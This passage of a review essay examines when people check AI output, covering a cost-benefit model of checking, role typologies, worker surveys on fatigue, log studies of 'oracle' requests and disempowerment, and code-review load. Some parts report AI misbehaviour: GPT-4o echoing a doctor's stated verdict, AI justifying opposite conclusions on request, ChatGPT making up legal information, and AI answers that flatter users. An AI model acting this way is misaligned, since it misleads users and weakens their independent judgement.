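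The person and the company can also disagree about whether a check is worthwhile, even when they hold the same beliefs about the AI. The finance manager skips an £8 check when she expects to bear 60% of the loss, because the check is then worth only £7.20 to her. The same check is worth £12 to the company, which bears all of the loss. This gives employers a reason to make some checks compulsory.

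The model suggests how each role might change checking, though no known study has measured these terms across the four roles:

- An AI in the ground-truth role mainly changes *p*. If the person believes that the answer cannot be wrong, *p* is zero, and no loss is large enough to make checking pay. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites a finding by Kapania and colleagues that fits this pattern: users in India often treated AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes.
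- An AI consultant leaves the decision with the person, which should keep *r* high. The value of checking then depends mostly on *d*, and so on how well she knows the subject.
- A user who acts as manager also has a high *r*, but long pieces of delegated work can raise *c* and lower *d*, because she has to reconstruct choices that she took no part in.
- An AI manager could lower *r*, if the person feels that she was only following instructions. It could also raise *c*, if questioning a task means missing a deadline or explaining herself to a superior. Whether a job title for the AI really shifts blame is a question for experiments.

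Mollick's experience shows how *c* and *d* can change as systems improve. He once advised people to treat AI as an intern or co-worker whose errors they would correct. Later he asked GPT-5 Pro to criticise the first major paper of his academic career, and in under ten minutes it found a small error, involving numbers in two linked tables, that no reviewer had noticed. He could confirm the error but not whether the system had carried out all the analyses it reported. He now compares such systems to wizards, because people receive their results without seeing how they produced them. Better systems lower *p*, which is a good reason to check less. But if their work is also harder to inspect, *d* falls and *c* rises, so checking may stop being worthwhile while serious errors remain. Mollick recommends "provisional trust", which means asking whether the output is useful enough for its purpose instead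 of whether it is completely correct.

The model leaves out habit and professional duty, which may lead one person to check every figure, even when the expected benefit is a few pence, and another never to check anything. It also leaves out what people learn by checking, including the skill they will need for the next check.

### Three published ways of describing roles

Other researchers have classified roles by looking at the systems people build, how people describe their use of AI, and what people do in conversation. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers in which language models supported human decisions and found 17 recurring patterns of interaction, or "archetypes". Depending on the archetype, the model might give a second opinion, argue against the person's choice, process data for them or judge another system's output. None is called a manager, but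 the review excluded autonomous systems designed to bypass human intervention, so it may have missed some systems that direct people's work. It also cites interviews in which clinicians described language models as tools, subordinates or consultants.

Chappidi and colleagues also tested whether the archetype changes the output. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 100 hospital scan reports and asked whether each showed a blood clot in the lungs. They had excluded the easy cases, which mentioned an embolism by name. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 95%, depending on the role and information in the prompt. When they asked for a second opinion, they told the model what a doctor had concluded. On six reports, the model agreed with the doctor whether the prompt said the doctor had found a clot or no clot. Someone who tells an AI consultant her own answer first may therefore get it back and mistake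 it for independent support.

They then had the model explain a verdict that another system had supposedly reached. For one report, it cited the same small defect in an artery as a sign of a clot when the verdict was positive, and as too slight to establish one when the verdict was negative. Both explanations could be fair if the scan was borderline, but asking an AI to justify an answer may still be a check with a low *d*, because the AI could have justified the opposite answer too. These tests had no human participants, so they show that a role can change a model's output but don't show whether it changes users' trust or checking. They also differ from role framing, where the output stays the same.

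For *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction*, Yang and Ma (2025) interviewed 31 academics about research and teaching. They looked at how the academics assessed the AI, what kind of trust they had in it and what standing they gave themselves as knowers. They identified five relationships: instrumental reliance, contingent delegation, co-agency collaboration, authority displacement and epistemic abstention. They concluded that these relationships depend on context and change over time. In the version published in 2026, *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction*, they again argue against fixed metaphors for AI. Interviews can reveal distinctions that matter to users, but they cannot establish how often those users check an answer.

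Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, compared what people said about AI with how they treated it. In three workshops, 22 qualitative researchers used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise fictional interviews and suggest research questions. Gulay and colleagues classified seven participants as directors, who gave the AI orders, and seven as trainers, who corrected and steered it. The rest were partners, students who sought guidance, or consumers who accepted its output with little involvement.

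People often described one role for the AI but acted on another, a gap that Gulay and colleagues call relational dissonance. One participant compared AI to a car he was driving, then praised it with "Excellent work!" Another told ChatGPT that it was an excellent qualitative researcher but soon began correcting its analysis. ChatGPT welcomed the corrections, and the two ended up exchanging compliments. Some participants moved from giving orders to collaborating to deferring within minutes. Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, arises within a person's mind, but Gulay and colleagues locate relational dissonance in the interaction between the person and the system. In their account, people therefore cannot resolve it just by changing their attitude.

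Some of this evidence has other possible explanations. A person who thanks a chatbot may just be polite, or may hope that praise will improve the next answer. The instructions also asked participants to work "in partnership" with the AI, and participants knew the workshop was about relationships with it. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that people who call AI a tool on a questionnaire will treat it as one.

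The published categories correspond only loosely to the roles of manager, consultant and ground truth. The matches for Yang and Ma are based on the names of their categories.

| Role | Chappidi and colleagues | Yang and Ma | Gulay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as manager | None; nearest is the "decision scaffolder", which divides a task into steps | None | None |
| AI as consultant | Second opinion, alternative perspectives | Co-agency collaboration | Partner, student |
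| User as manager | Data processor | Contingent delegation | Director, trainer |
| AI as ground truth | Judge, if the person accepts its verdict unchecked | Authority displacement | Consumer |

### Automation, collaboration and changes of role

If people drift between roles, Autor and Manyika (2025) argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, designers still can't build one system that suits every role within a single task. An automation tool, such as an automatic gearbox, replaces the user's expertise and has to work almost perfectly, whereas a collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope, needs that expertise and can be useful even if it is quite fallible. They claim that an automation tool that fails will also be a bad collaboration tool, because it gives the expert little help when she has to step in.

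Autor and Manyika give the example of CheXpert, an AI tool for reading chest X-rays. It performed better than two-thirds of the radiologists in an experiment, but giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their results on average. The radiologists often overrode the tool when it was confident and followed it when it was uncertain. Autor and Manyika attribute this partly to a design that offered a verdict but no way to discuss it. They also contrast the autopilot of Air France Flight 447, which handed control back to a startled crew in 2009, with the head-up display, which projects flight data into the view of a pilot who is still flying. These cases illustrate the argument well, but they don't isolate the effect of the design, since a display and an autopilot do different jobs.

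The argument also depends on what counts as one task. Autor and Manyika accept that a word processor can check grammar automatically while the writer decides what to say. Ending the cleaning contract likewise involves a calculation, a letter and a decision about whether to leave, and a company could automate the calculation without automating the decision. An automated system for the calculation would return only the date, whereas a collaborative one would also show the clauses it had used, so the finance manager might notice that it had ignored the one about posting. If this reduced the cost of her check to £2 and raised *d* to 0.8, checking would pay even if she believed only 1% of dates were wrong, because the benefit would be £2.56.

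Whether checking pays also depends on the user's expertise. Autor and Manyika observe that experts tend to use chatbots to develop ideas, while novices often treat them as oracles. They add that checking every suggestion can cancel the time saved. In the model, a novice who would find only 20% of errors gains £3.20 from a check that costs £8, so checking the answer herself does not pay. She would do better to ask a colleague who knows contracts, but she must first recognise that she is a novice.

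The AI is therefore unlikely to keep one role through a whole piece of work. Even among the research systems that Chappidi and colleagues reviewed, 48 of the 113 papers combined at least two archetypes. In a single morning, the finance manager might receive the task from an AI system (manager), ask a chatbot for the date (ground truth), tell it to write the letter (subordinate) and ask whether the letter is too blunt (consultant).

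Such changes can carry an unchecked answer into work that she later checks carefully. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* distinguishes between a belief taken directly from an AI and a network of beliefs built up through repeated use. The finance manager, who accepted 1 May at the start, may read the letter three times, improve its tone and confirm the date against her calendar.

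## Surveys and interviews: how much strain and checking people report

Surveys and interviews are better evidence of how much strain people feel than of how well they check. The finance manager who reads her letter three times and still misses the wrong date could truthfully report that working with AI tires her and that she checks its output carefully. She knows how tired she is, but she doesn't know that her checks missed the error.

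### What workers said about "AI brain fry"

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, published in Harvard Business Review in March 2026, describes a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside, wrote the article. Apart from the sample size, the figures below come from press reports.

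The survey asked workers whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of those who used AI said yes. These workers described a buzzing feeling or a mental fog, with headaches, poor concentration and slower decisions. The researchers distinguish this fatigue from burnout, in which chronic stress at work leads to exhaustion, negative feelings and lower effectiveness.

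One finance director went back and forth with an AI over ideas, data and structure until "I couldn't even comprehend if what I had created even made sense", and then stopped until the next day. In Nelson and Narens's terms, monitoring still worked well enough for the director to notice the loss of understanding, and the decision to stop was control. If the document had been due that evening, the director might have sent it anyway.

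The 14% doesn't show how many workers feel this way now, because someone who had one bad afternoon two years ago would answer yes, as would someone who has a headache every day. Workers also had to diagnose the cause of their own fatigue. And because the question joins use, interaction and oversight with "and/or", a yes could come from someone worn out by judging the AI's work, which is a metacognitive demand, or by typing prompts all day.

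The survey also compared workers by how much oversight their AI use required, which bears more directly on the user as manager. Those whose AI use required more oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*. High oversight included reading and interpreting generated text, and low oversight included leaving an agent to complete administrative tasks. The theory of metacognitive demand would predict this pattern.

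The direction of these differences is more reliable than their size. Rogelberg does not give the rating scale, and a percentage change in a rating depends on how researchers number the options. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rise from 3.00 to 3.42 is 14%. If the same options were numbered from 0 to 4, the rise would be from 2.00 to 2.42, or 21%. The amount of oversight also depends on the job. Someone who reviews AI-drafted contracts may well have had a more tiring job before AI arrived than someone whose agent books meeting rooms.

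Workers' ratings of their own productivity rose and then fell with the number of AI tools they used. Rocking Robots' *AI overuse can cause cognitive fatigue in workers* puts the peak at about three tools, and Rogelberg describes a steep fall at four or more. The comparison is between different people and doesn't follow the same people as they add tools, so it doesn't show that a company should limit its staff to three. Workers may take up a fourth tool because the first three aren't solving their problem. The count is also imprecise, since a "tool" could be a grammar checker or a program that runs ten agents.

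Rocking Robots reports 39% more major errors among workers with brain fry, but this figure comes from a questionnaire, so it includes only errors that people noticed, remembered and admitted. It also reports that intention to leave was roughly 10% higher among these workers, while Rogelberg reports 34% for workers with brain fry and 25% for those without. These figures agree only if the 10% means percentage points, because 34 is 36% more than 25. Even if all 1,488 workers surveyed used AI, only about 208 would have reported brain fry. The nine-point gap would then have a margin of error of about seven points either way, and the margin would be wider if fewer of the 1,488 used AI.

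BCG is more cautious about causes than some of the coverage. BCG writes in its summary of *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion, while Rogelberg's article ran under a headline that AI brain fry was "making workers more exhausted". A one-time survey cannot establish the cause, because exhausted workers may find oversight harder, or employers may give the most AI tools to the people with the most work. Bedard told Axios that the team began the study partly because they saw the problem in people known as high performers, who may already have had heavy workloads.

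Studies that follow people over time can better show the order of events. Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study of a US technology firm with 200 staff, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They found that AI tools increased employees' workload, which then led to more burnout, but they studied only one firm.

Workers in the BCG survey were less emotionally exhausted when AI replaced repetitive tasks, and brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support. BCG concludes that how organisations shape the use of AI matters more than how much each person uses it. This may be right, but BCG advises companies on reorganising work around AI, so a replication by researchers without that commercial interest would be more convincing.

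### Where the effort goes

A year earlier, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, had asked what kind of effort people spend when they work with AI. They used Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three real examples of this use, if possible one each of the AI creating something, providing information and giving advice. The researchers kept 936 examples after removing vague and repeated ones.

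For each example, participants compared the effort of six kinds of thinking with and without AI. The six came from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, and ranged from recalling facts to evaluating quality. In most examples, participants said AI reduced the effort, though the share was 79% for comprehension and only 55% for evaluation. They reported more effort with AI for evaluation in about 16% of examples, compared with 4% or 5% for each of the other five kinds.

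Their written answers help explain the difference. Lee and colleagues found that effort had moved from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into the work, and from carrying out tasks to overseeing them. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws lost time checking its answers because it made up information to support his argument. Another participant, who had to adapt generated code to his existing program, found it "more effort than just doing it myself in the end". Lee and colleagues called the work of oversight "stewardship", which they thought fitted better than words like "teammate" and "supervisor", because the person remains responsible even though the AI produces the material.

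AI could reduce the effort of each task but increase the number of tasks, which could explain why most of these workers reported less effort while some workers in the BCG survey felt exhausted. If each budget report takes the finance manager 30% less effort but she produces twice as many, her total effort rises by 40% (0.7 × 2 = 1.4). Bedard gave Rogelberg a similar explanation, that people were getting far more done but felt there were "too many decisions to make".

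"Less effort" is also an ambiguous answer. According to Lee and colleagues, it could mean that the AI supported the person's thinking, that it did some of the thinking for them, or that the person thought less. Some participants confused an easier task with easier critical thinking, often when they were satisfied with the output.

### Does trust reduce checking?

Researchers in the older tradition that Pyae criticises expect people to check a system less when they trust it more. Some of Lee and colleagues' results seem to support this. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 examples (59%). They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the AI's output.

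Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, while each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task was associated with 30% higher odds. For a worker with an even chance of reporting critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI corresponds to a 33% chance, and one more point of confidence in her own ability to a 56% chance. Confidence in one's ability to evaluate the output was also associated with higher odds. The evidence was much stronger for confidence in the AI than for either kind of self-confidence.

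These associations do not show that confidence in the AI makes people careless. Checking could instead lower confidence in the AI, because people who check more will catch more of its mistakes. Lee and colleagues also did not test whether confident workers were better at their tasks, and experiments that score people's answers have found overconfidence in AI-assisted work.

Critical thinking in this survey was broader than checking and could include setting a goal, rewriting a prompt or changing the tone of an email. The closest activity to checking was cross-referencing, which 114 of the 319 participants described. One nurse compared a ChatGPT leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Others used manuals, web searches, their own knowledge or a second AI tool.

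The reasons that participants gave for not thinking critically match the terms of the simple model of when checking pays.

| Term in the model | Reason participants gave | Number out of 319 |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, the chance of an error | They trusted or relied on the AI for the task | 83 |
| *d*, the chance of finding it | They struggled to inspect the output, for example because they didn't know the subject | 58 |
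| *r*, their share of the loss | Critical thinking was not part of their job | 11 |
| *L*, the size of the loss | The task was trivial | 55 |
| *c*, the cost of checking | They had no time | 44 |

A sales representative with a daily quota said he used AI to save time and had little time to think about the result. A marketing writer left verification to another part of the team. By contrast, 116 participants said they thought critically to avoid a bad outcome, such as the suspension a pharmacist could have faced over a faulty document. The counts come from open-ended answers, so they show which reasons came to mind but not how much each one mattered. Still, they suggest that trust is only one of several things that determine whether people check.

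Lee and colleagues also measured overall trust in generative AI. After they accounted for confidence in the particular task, overall trust had no detectable association with critical thinking, so the apparent support for the older view disappears. They suggest that the ratings for each task had already captured the influence of overall trust.

Pyae found no association between general trust and checking either. He surveyed 153 people recruited through technology-oriented online communities. Most used chatbots frequently, about 70% were students, and three-quarters came from computing or engineering. While 37% agreed that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers, 67% agreed that they double-checked its information before acting on it. The correlation between the two responses was 0.01, where −1 would mean that people who trusted the chatbot more always checked it less.

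Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, that people do regardless of how much they trust the AI. One respondent wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, but always checked the response. Another called the chatbot a "teammate without judgment" and added that one still had to double-check. This person had a friendly view of the AI's role but still claimed to check its responses.

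The data rule out a strong negative relationship between trust and checking, but not a modest one. Five respondents gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, which suggests that they weren't reading them. When Pyae removed these five, the correlation changed to −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Measuring each concept with a single question also pulls correlations towards zero. If both questions had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 means no measurement error, a true correlation of −0.20 would appear as −0.12. Pyae accepts that his result does not prove that trust and checking are independent.

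Comments from Pyae's respondents also give some support to the view he opposes. One respondent checked because of doubt, having seen chatbots make mistakes in calculus and discrete mathematics, "so I always recheck final results". Respondents were also selective, with 68% saying they always verified facts, 52% numbers, and only 37% creative ideas. Pyae interprets the range of outputs people check as a sign of routine. It could equally mean that people check where they expect errors, or where there is a standard to check against.

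The two surveys may be measuring trust at different levels. Suppose the finance manager and a colleague both trust the AI with spelling but not with contract dates, and both check only the dates. When asked how much they trust AI in general, she thinks of the spelling and answers 4, while he thinks of the dates and answers 2. When asked whether they usually check, both answer 4. Their answers show no link between trust and checking, even though both checked only what they didn't trust the AI to get right. Lee and See's idea of functional specificity allows for this case. A better test would be to ask the same people about trust and checking across many tasks and analyse each person's answers separately.

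Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, describe another way trust and behaviour can differ. They interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of explanations about electrical engineering, one from a human source and one from an AI. Some of the explanations were deliberately wrong. At first the pairs had no labels. Later the researchers labelled them correctly in one round and swapped the labels in another.

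The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but said they turned to AI more often. One didn't want to bother the assistants. Another thought AI was terrible at maths but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." A third knew that AI made mistakes but used it "way more than I probably should" because nobody would judge him. Pal and colleagues argue that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on access, anonymity and the fear of looking foolish.

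Interviews with eight students can show that low trust and heavy use occur together, but not how common the combination is. The students also reported their own reliance, and they often described how frequently they consulted the AI rather than whether they acted on its output. A student who often asks an AI consultant for help but works through each answer line by line uses it heavily but may rely on it very little. The interviews therefore don't rule out that trust reduces checking once a person has an answer.

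In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR, a system that helps researchers with systematic literature reviews, which summarise the studies on a topic by a documented method. The user has to approve the search, choose the papers and validate the final report before the work can proceed. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, watched a short tutorial and used the system for about 15 minutes. They then answered a single question about both trust and checking, rating how far they trusted the system's summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

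Twenty-two of the 63, or 35%, chose 4 or 5 on the five-point scale. Another 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of the participants would accept unverified summaries, which would put the AI in the ground-truth role. But participants rated their trust, and no one observed whether they accepted a summary unchecked. They also had little reason to be careful, because no real review depended on the result. Because one question covered both trust and checking, the answers cannot show whether one affects the other.

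The trust rating may partly reflect a general liking for AI. Participants who gave higher ratings also expected to save more time, though none of them had completed a full review and the questionnaire had no option for saving no time. Islam and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory because they had collected the data to evaluate the system's usability. Their concern about checkpoints is still reasonable, since clicking a button to confirm a report doesn't show that the person read it.

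### Reported strain and actual checking

The headline figures from the three surveys that asked about scrutiny or checking could give the impression that they measure the same thing.

| Survey | Figure | Share of what | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyae | 67% | People | Agreement that they double-check before acting |
| Lee and colleagues | 59% | Examples of work | A report of critical thinking, which may or may not include checking |
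| Islam and colleagues | 35% | People | High trust without additional human checking |

None of these results measures the share of AI outputs that people check. A manager who compares all of the report's 300 figures with the ledger, one who compares three, and one who only rereads the report might all agree that they double-check. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are, as Pyae acknowledges.

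Even honest respondents can report only what they remember. Someone who accepts an AI's answer because nothing about it seems doubtful makes no decision she could later recall, so the checks people skip most easily may be the hardest for them to report. She also won't remember errors she missed, so if she says her checks usually work, she is counting only the errors she caught.

Self-reports are more reliable for strain, because people experience fatigue directly. If workers say that reviewing AI output exhausts them, that is good evidence that they feel exhausted, weaker evidence of the cause, and weaker still of a change over time. Lee and colleagues' participants had to compare their effort with how the same task felt without AI, which someone who has used AI every week for two years may not remember well. Ratings collected immediately after each task, with some tasks done with AI and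 some without, would depend less on memory.

People can also give reasons that a record of their behaviour would not show, such as the student's fear of judgement or the marketing writer's belief that colleagues would do the checking. Surveys can count the companies that put AI agents on their organisation charts, but only the people who work with an agent can say whether they think of it as a colleague. Of these surveys, Lee and colleagues' comes closest to comparing roles. It found no detectable difference in critical thinking between tasks in which the AI created something, provided information or gave advice. A person who asks for advice may still treat the answer as ground truth.

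Looking only at the finished work would not solve the problem because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a person who uses the AI's text unchanged may have judged it carefully first. They suggest asking people to think aloud as they work, or collecting data and short survey answers inside the tool. For the finance manager, researchers could put a wrong figure in the budget report, then record whether she opens the ledger and whether she finds the mistake.

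## Records of real use: the roles people give an AI and how its work is reviewed

Chat logs and code repositories record what people did with an AI at the time, so they don't depend on memory as surveys do. They can show how people phrase their requests and, in some workplaces, who approved the AI's work. But a log of the finance manager's chat wouldn't show whether she had the contract open beside her.

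### Asking an AI what to think or do

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people bring subjective personal questions to AI, such as whether to quit a job. They call the AI an oracle when someone treats it as an all-knowing authority on such a question. For each of four tasks, they distinguish requests for the AI to settle the matter from requests for help in settling it.

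| Task | Oracle role | Example | Non-oracle role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer | Asking for several ways to read the text |
| Judging what is right or reasonable | Evaluator | Asking whether a manager's criticism was unfair | Deliberator | Asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair |
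| Choosing an action | Decision-maker | Asking for a plan for the evening | Strategist | Asking for some options for the evening |
| Writing | Ghost-writer | Asking for an email that requests an extension | Editor | Asking for a shorter version of one's own email |

An oracle resembles an AI in the ground-truth role, whose answers people accept without an independent check, but many of the questions people ask an oracle have no ground truth. If the finance manager asks whether she was unfair to a junior accountant, she has no ledger to compare the answer with, and researchers can't count how often she accepts a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues therefore look at how much of the judging people ask the AI to do.

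People who ask for a verdict don't always accept it. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflected what they already preferred. In the same way, someone could ask an AI whether to take a job, be told "no", and realise from their disappointment that they want it. Cheng and colleagues argue that AI is less suited to this than a coin or an ancient oracle, because its answers are specific and confident and often agree with the user.

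The researchers applied the typology to two public datasets. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024. A language model first removed the WildChat prompts with no personal or subjective element, which left about 60,000. ThoughtTrace has 8,526 prompts that 1,058 people wrote for newer systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then assigned each prompt one of the eight roles or none. About 18% of the filtered WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts received a role. These figures include the non-oracle roles. As a share of all WildChat prompts, before filtering, the figure would be much smaller than 18%.

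To validate Gemini's labels, two researchers independently classified 219 messages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each researcher agreed with Gemini's labels about as well as with the other researcher's, though people can reasonably disagree about which role a message fits. One researcher also checked 100 messages that Gemini had left without a role and found that 98 did not need one.

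When people asked about themselves, other people or what was right, more than 90% of their requests took the oracle form in both datasets. The share was about 45% for requests about choosing an action and a little over half for writing requests. The 90% figure may partly reflect how people ordinarily phrase questions. "Why do I keep procrastinating?" counts as a request to an interpreter, but someone who asked a friend this would hardly seem to be giving up her judgement. Few people would think to ask for a list of common reasons for procrastination instead.

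Cheng and colleagues also recruited 52 people who donated labels from their own ChatGPT or Claude histories, covering about 141,000 messages between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily over time (a correlation of 0.80), but the correlation doesn't show how large the rise was. The models also changed over this period, so people may have asked for more verdicts because the systems had become better at giving them. The donors were also unusual, since they already used AI for personal matters and had at least 50 past conversations.

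Before they saw the analysis, the donors reported which roles they used most. Only 12 of the 52 named their most frequent role correctly. Decision-maker came fourth in their reports but first in their logs, while deliberator came second in their reports and second to last in their logs. Cheng and colleagues conclude that people often don't realise how much they use AI as an oracle. Some donors may instead have been describing what they did with the answers. A person who asks "Should I take the job?" and then discusses the reply with her sister could honestly say that the AI helped her think.

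All but one of the donors accepted the analysis of their logs as accurate, 35 expressed surprise, and 19 planned to use AI less as an oracle. One wrote, "I did not realize how much I guess I rely on the AI". An AI had produced the analysis, so the donors were trusting its account of their behaviour over their own memory, although they could compare it with example prompts from their histories.

Two further studies investigated causes. In the first, 520 people discussed a personal decision either with an acknowledged AI or with an AI playing a human, which they believed was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the acknowledged AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. Beliefs about the partner probably contributed to this gap, but an AI playing a human may also write in a way that prompts different questions. The second study reanalysed a three-week trial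 with 1,015 people. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to a flattering AI, 5.5% to one that contradicted users, and 4.4% to a balanced one. The AI's behaviour therefore changed the share of oracle requests by only about one percentage point.

When Cheng and colleagues told models that the user wanted to work the matter out alone, the models gave fewer verdicts. Further training had a similar effect. In a test with 200 people, participants preferred the original answers overall, but chose the retrained model's when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.

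### Ceding judgement to Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more serious loss of judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

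They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest when she otherwise wouldn't. It could also draft a public comment that misstates her position, and she could send it because she is short of time. Deferring to an AI doesn't count as disempowerment by itself, just as following a doctor's advice doesn't. Nor does losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, if the person can still see the world accurately and act on her values.

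It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". For value judgements, it might be moderate if a user regularly asks whether she is a good person, and severe if she says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance.

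Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe forms, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. In the value-judgement cases, users typically asked for moral verdicts on themselves or people they knew, and rarely disputed the answers.

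Small classifier errors can greatly distort the measured rate of events this rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of a rate of 0.076%. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating, but on a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The screening step also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, which would make the reported rates too low.

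Sharma and colleagues measured "authority projection", in which users place the AI's judgement above their own. In the 539 conversations that a classifier labelled this way, users most often treated Claude as an expert, mentor or adviser. The classifier had included the next largest group by mistake, as these users put themselves above the AI, for example by making it call them "Master". Conversations with more authority projection were more likely to show signs of actual harm, but deference may not have caused it, since people in distress may be more likely both to defer and to make choices they regret.

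Such signs were rare. About 0.048% of conversations suggested that the user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and 0.018% that the user had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some users sent a message Claude had drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, since a person who regrets a message has little reason to tell the AI. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average, so a thumbs-up is poor evidence that the user kept control of their own judgement.

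The two studies can't be combined into a single rate of how often people hand their judgement to an AI, because they measure different things. Asking an AI to write a polite refusal is an oracle request by Cheng and colleagues' definition, but Sharma and colleagues would see little potential for harm unless the person was handing over decisions that mattered to her.

### Measuring who shapes the goal

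People can also give up part of a decision without asking for a verdict. Kewenig and colleagues cite a finding that AI makes 11–26% of the "goal-shaping" contributions in real conversations. The figure comes from Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, who analysed 638 conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Their system, CoTrace, uses language models to work through each conversation in four stages:

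1. It identifies the outcome the person wants and splits each message into small actions. It labels each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither.
2. It lists the requirements for the outcome, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan, and records who introduced or changed each one.
3. It judges whether each action influenced each requirement directly, indirectly or not at all.
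4. It adds up the influence scores for each speaker and each type of action.

For a requirement *r*, the contribution of speaker *p* in role *ρ* is

*M*(*p*, *ρ*, *r*) = Σ *I*(*a* → *r*)

where the sum covers the actions *a* that the speaker took in that role, and *I* is the influence score. Suppose that a direct influence scores 1 and an indirect one 0.5. The finance manager sets five requirements for her budget report, one of them only after the AI asks whether she wants a comparison with last year. The AI adds a sixth, to leave out one-off purchases. She scores 5 and the AI scores 1.5, so its share of the goal-shaping is 1.5 / 6.5, or 23%, even if it writes every word of the report. In this simple version every requirement counts equally, although leaving out one-off purchases could change the totals far more than a limit on the number of pages.

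The share may also omit an important kind of influence. In a small sample of requirements that users had introduced under the AI's indirect influence, Kim and colleagues found that 60% were responses to something the AI had produced. The finance manager, for example, realised that she wanted to apologise only after reading a stiff draft. Producing a draft counts as execution, so under the formula its effect on her goal would not add to the AI's share of goal-shaping.

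The AI rarely set the overall outcome but often supplied the details. In ordinary chats, it introduced 47% of the requirements for data analysis, 38% for planning and 33% for academic writing. In separate logs of people working with AI agents, the agents introduced only 5% to 18% of the requirements for the same kinds of task. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a lack of initiative. But CoTrace looks for explicit goals, so it may miss decisions that an agent makes without mentioning them, such as which months to compare. In simulations where AI played both user and assistant, requiring a message before each action raised the assistant's share of requirements from 24.5% to 42.9%. When the simulated user gave only vague directions, the assistant's share rose from 31% to 70%, which fits the theory that users leave more decisions to the AI when they haven't worked out what they want.

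Kewenig and colleagues take the 11–26% as a sign that users overestimate their own contributions. The logs can't establish this because they don't include users' estimates. In a separate study, Kim and colleagues asked ten people to rate their contributions to a travel plan before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis. On a five-point scale, participants lowered their ratings for execution by 1.8 points on average but raised their ratings for goal-shaping by 0.2. If CoTrace was right, they had mainly overestimated how much of the work they had done. They may also have adjusted their answers to match the scores they were shown.

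### Reviewing twice as much code

Software companies keep records of code approvals as well as conversations. A developer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, and colleagues usually review it before merging it into the main version. The reviewers' task is like the manager's but harder, because they may be judging work that an AI produced from instructions they never saw.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. This increase also includes the effect of company-wide changes.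 In the main estimate, which accounts for those changes, AI use is associated with a rise to about 1.46 times the baseline.

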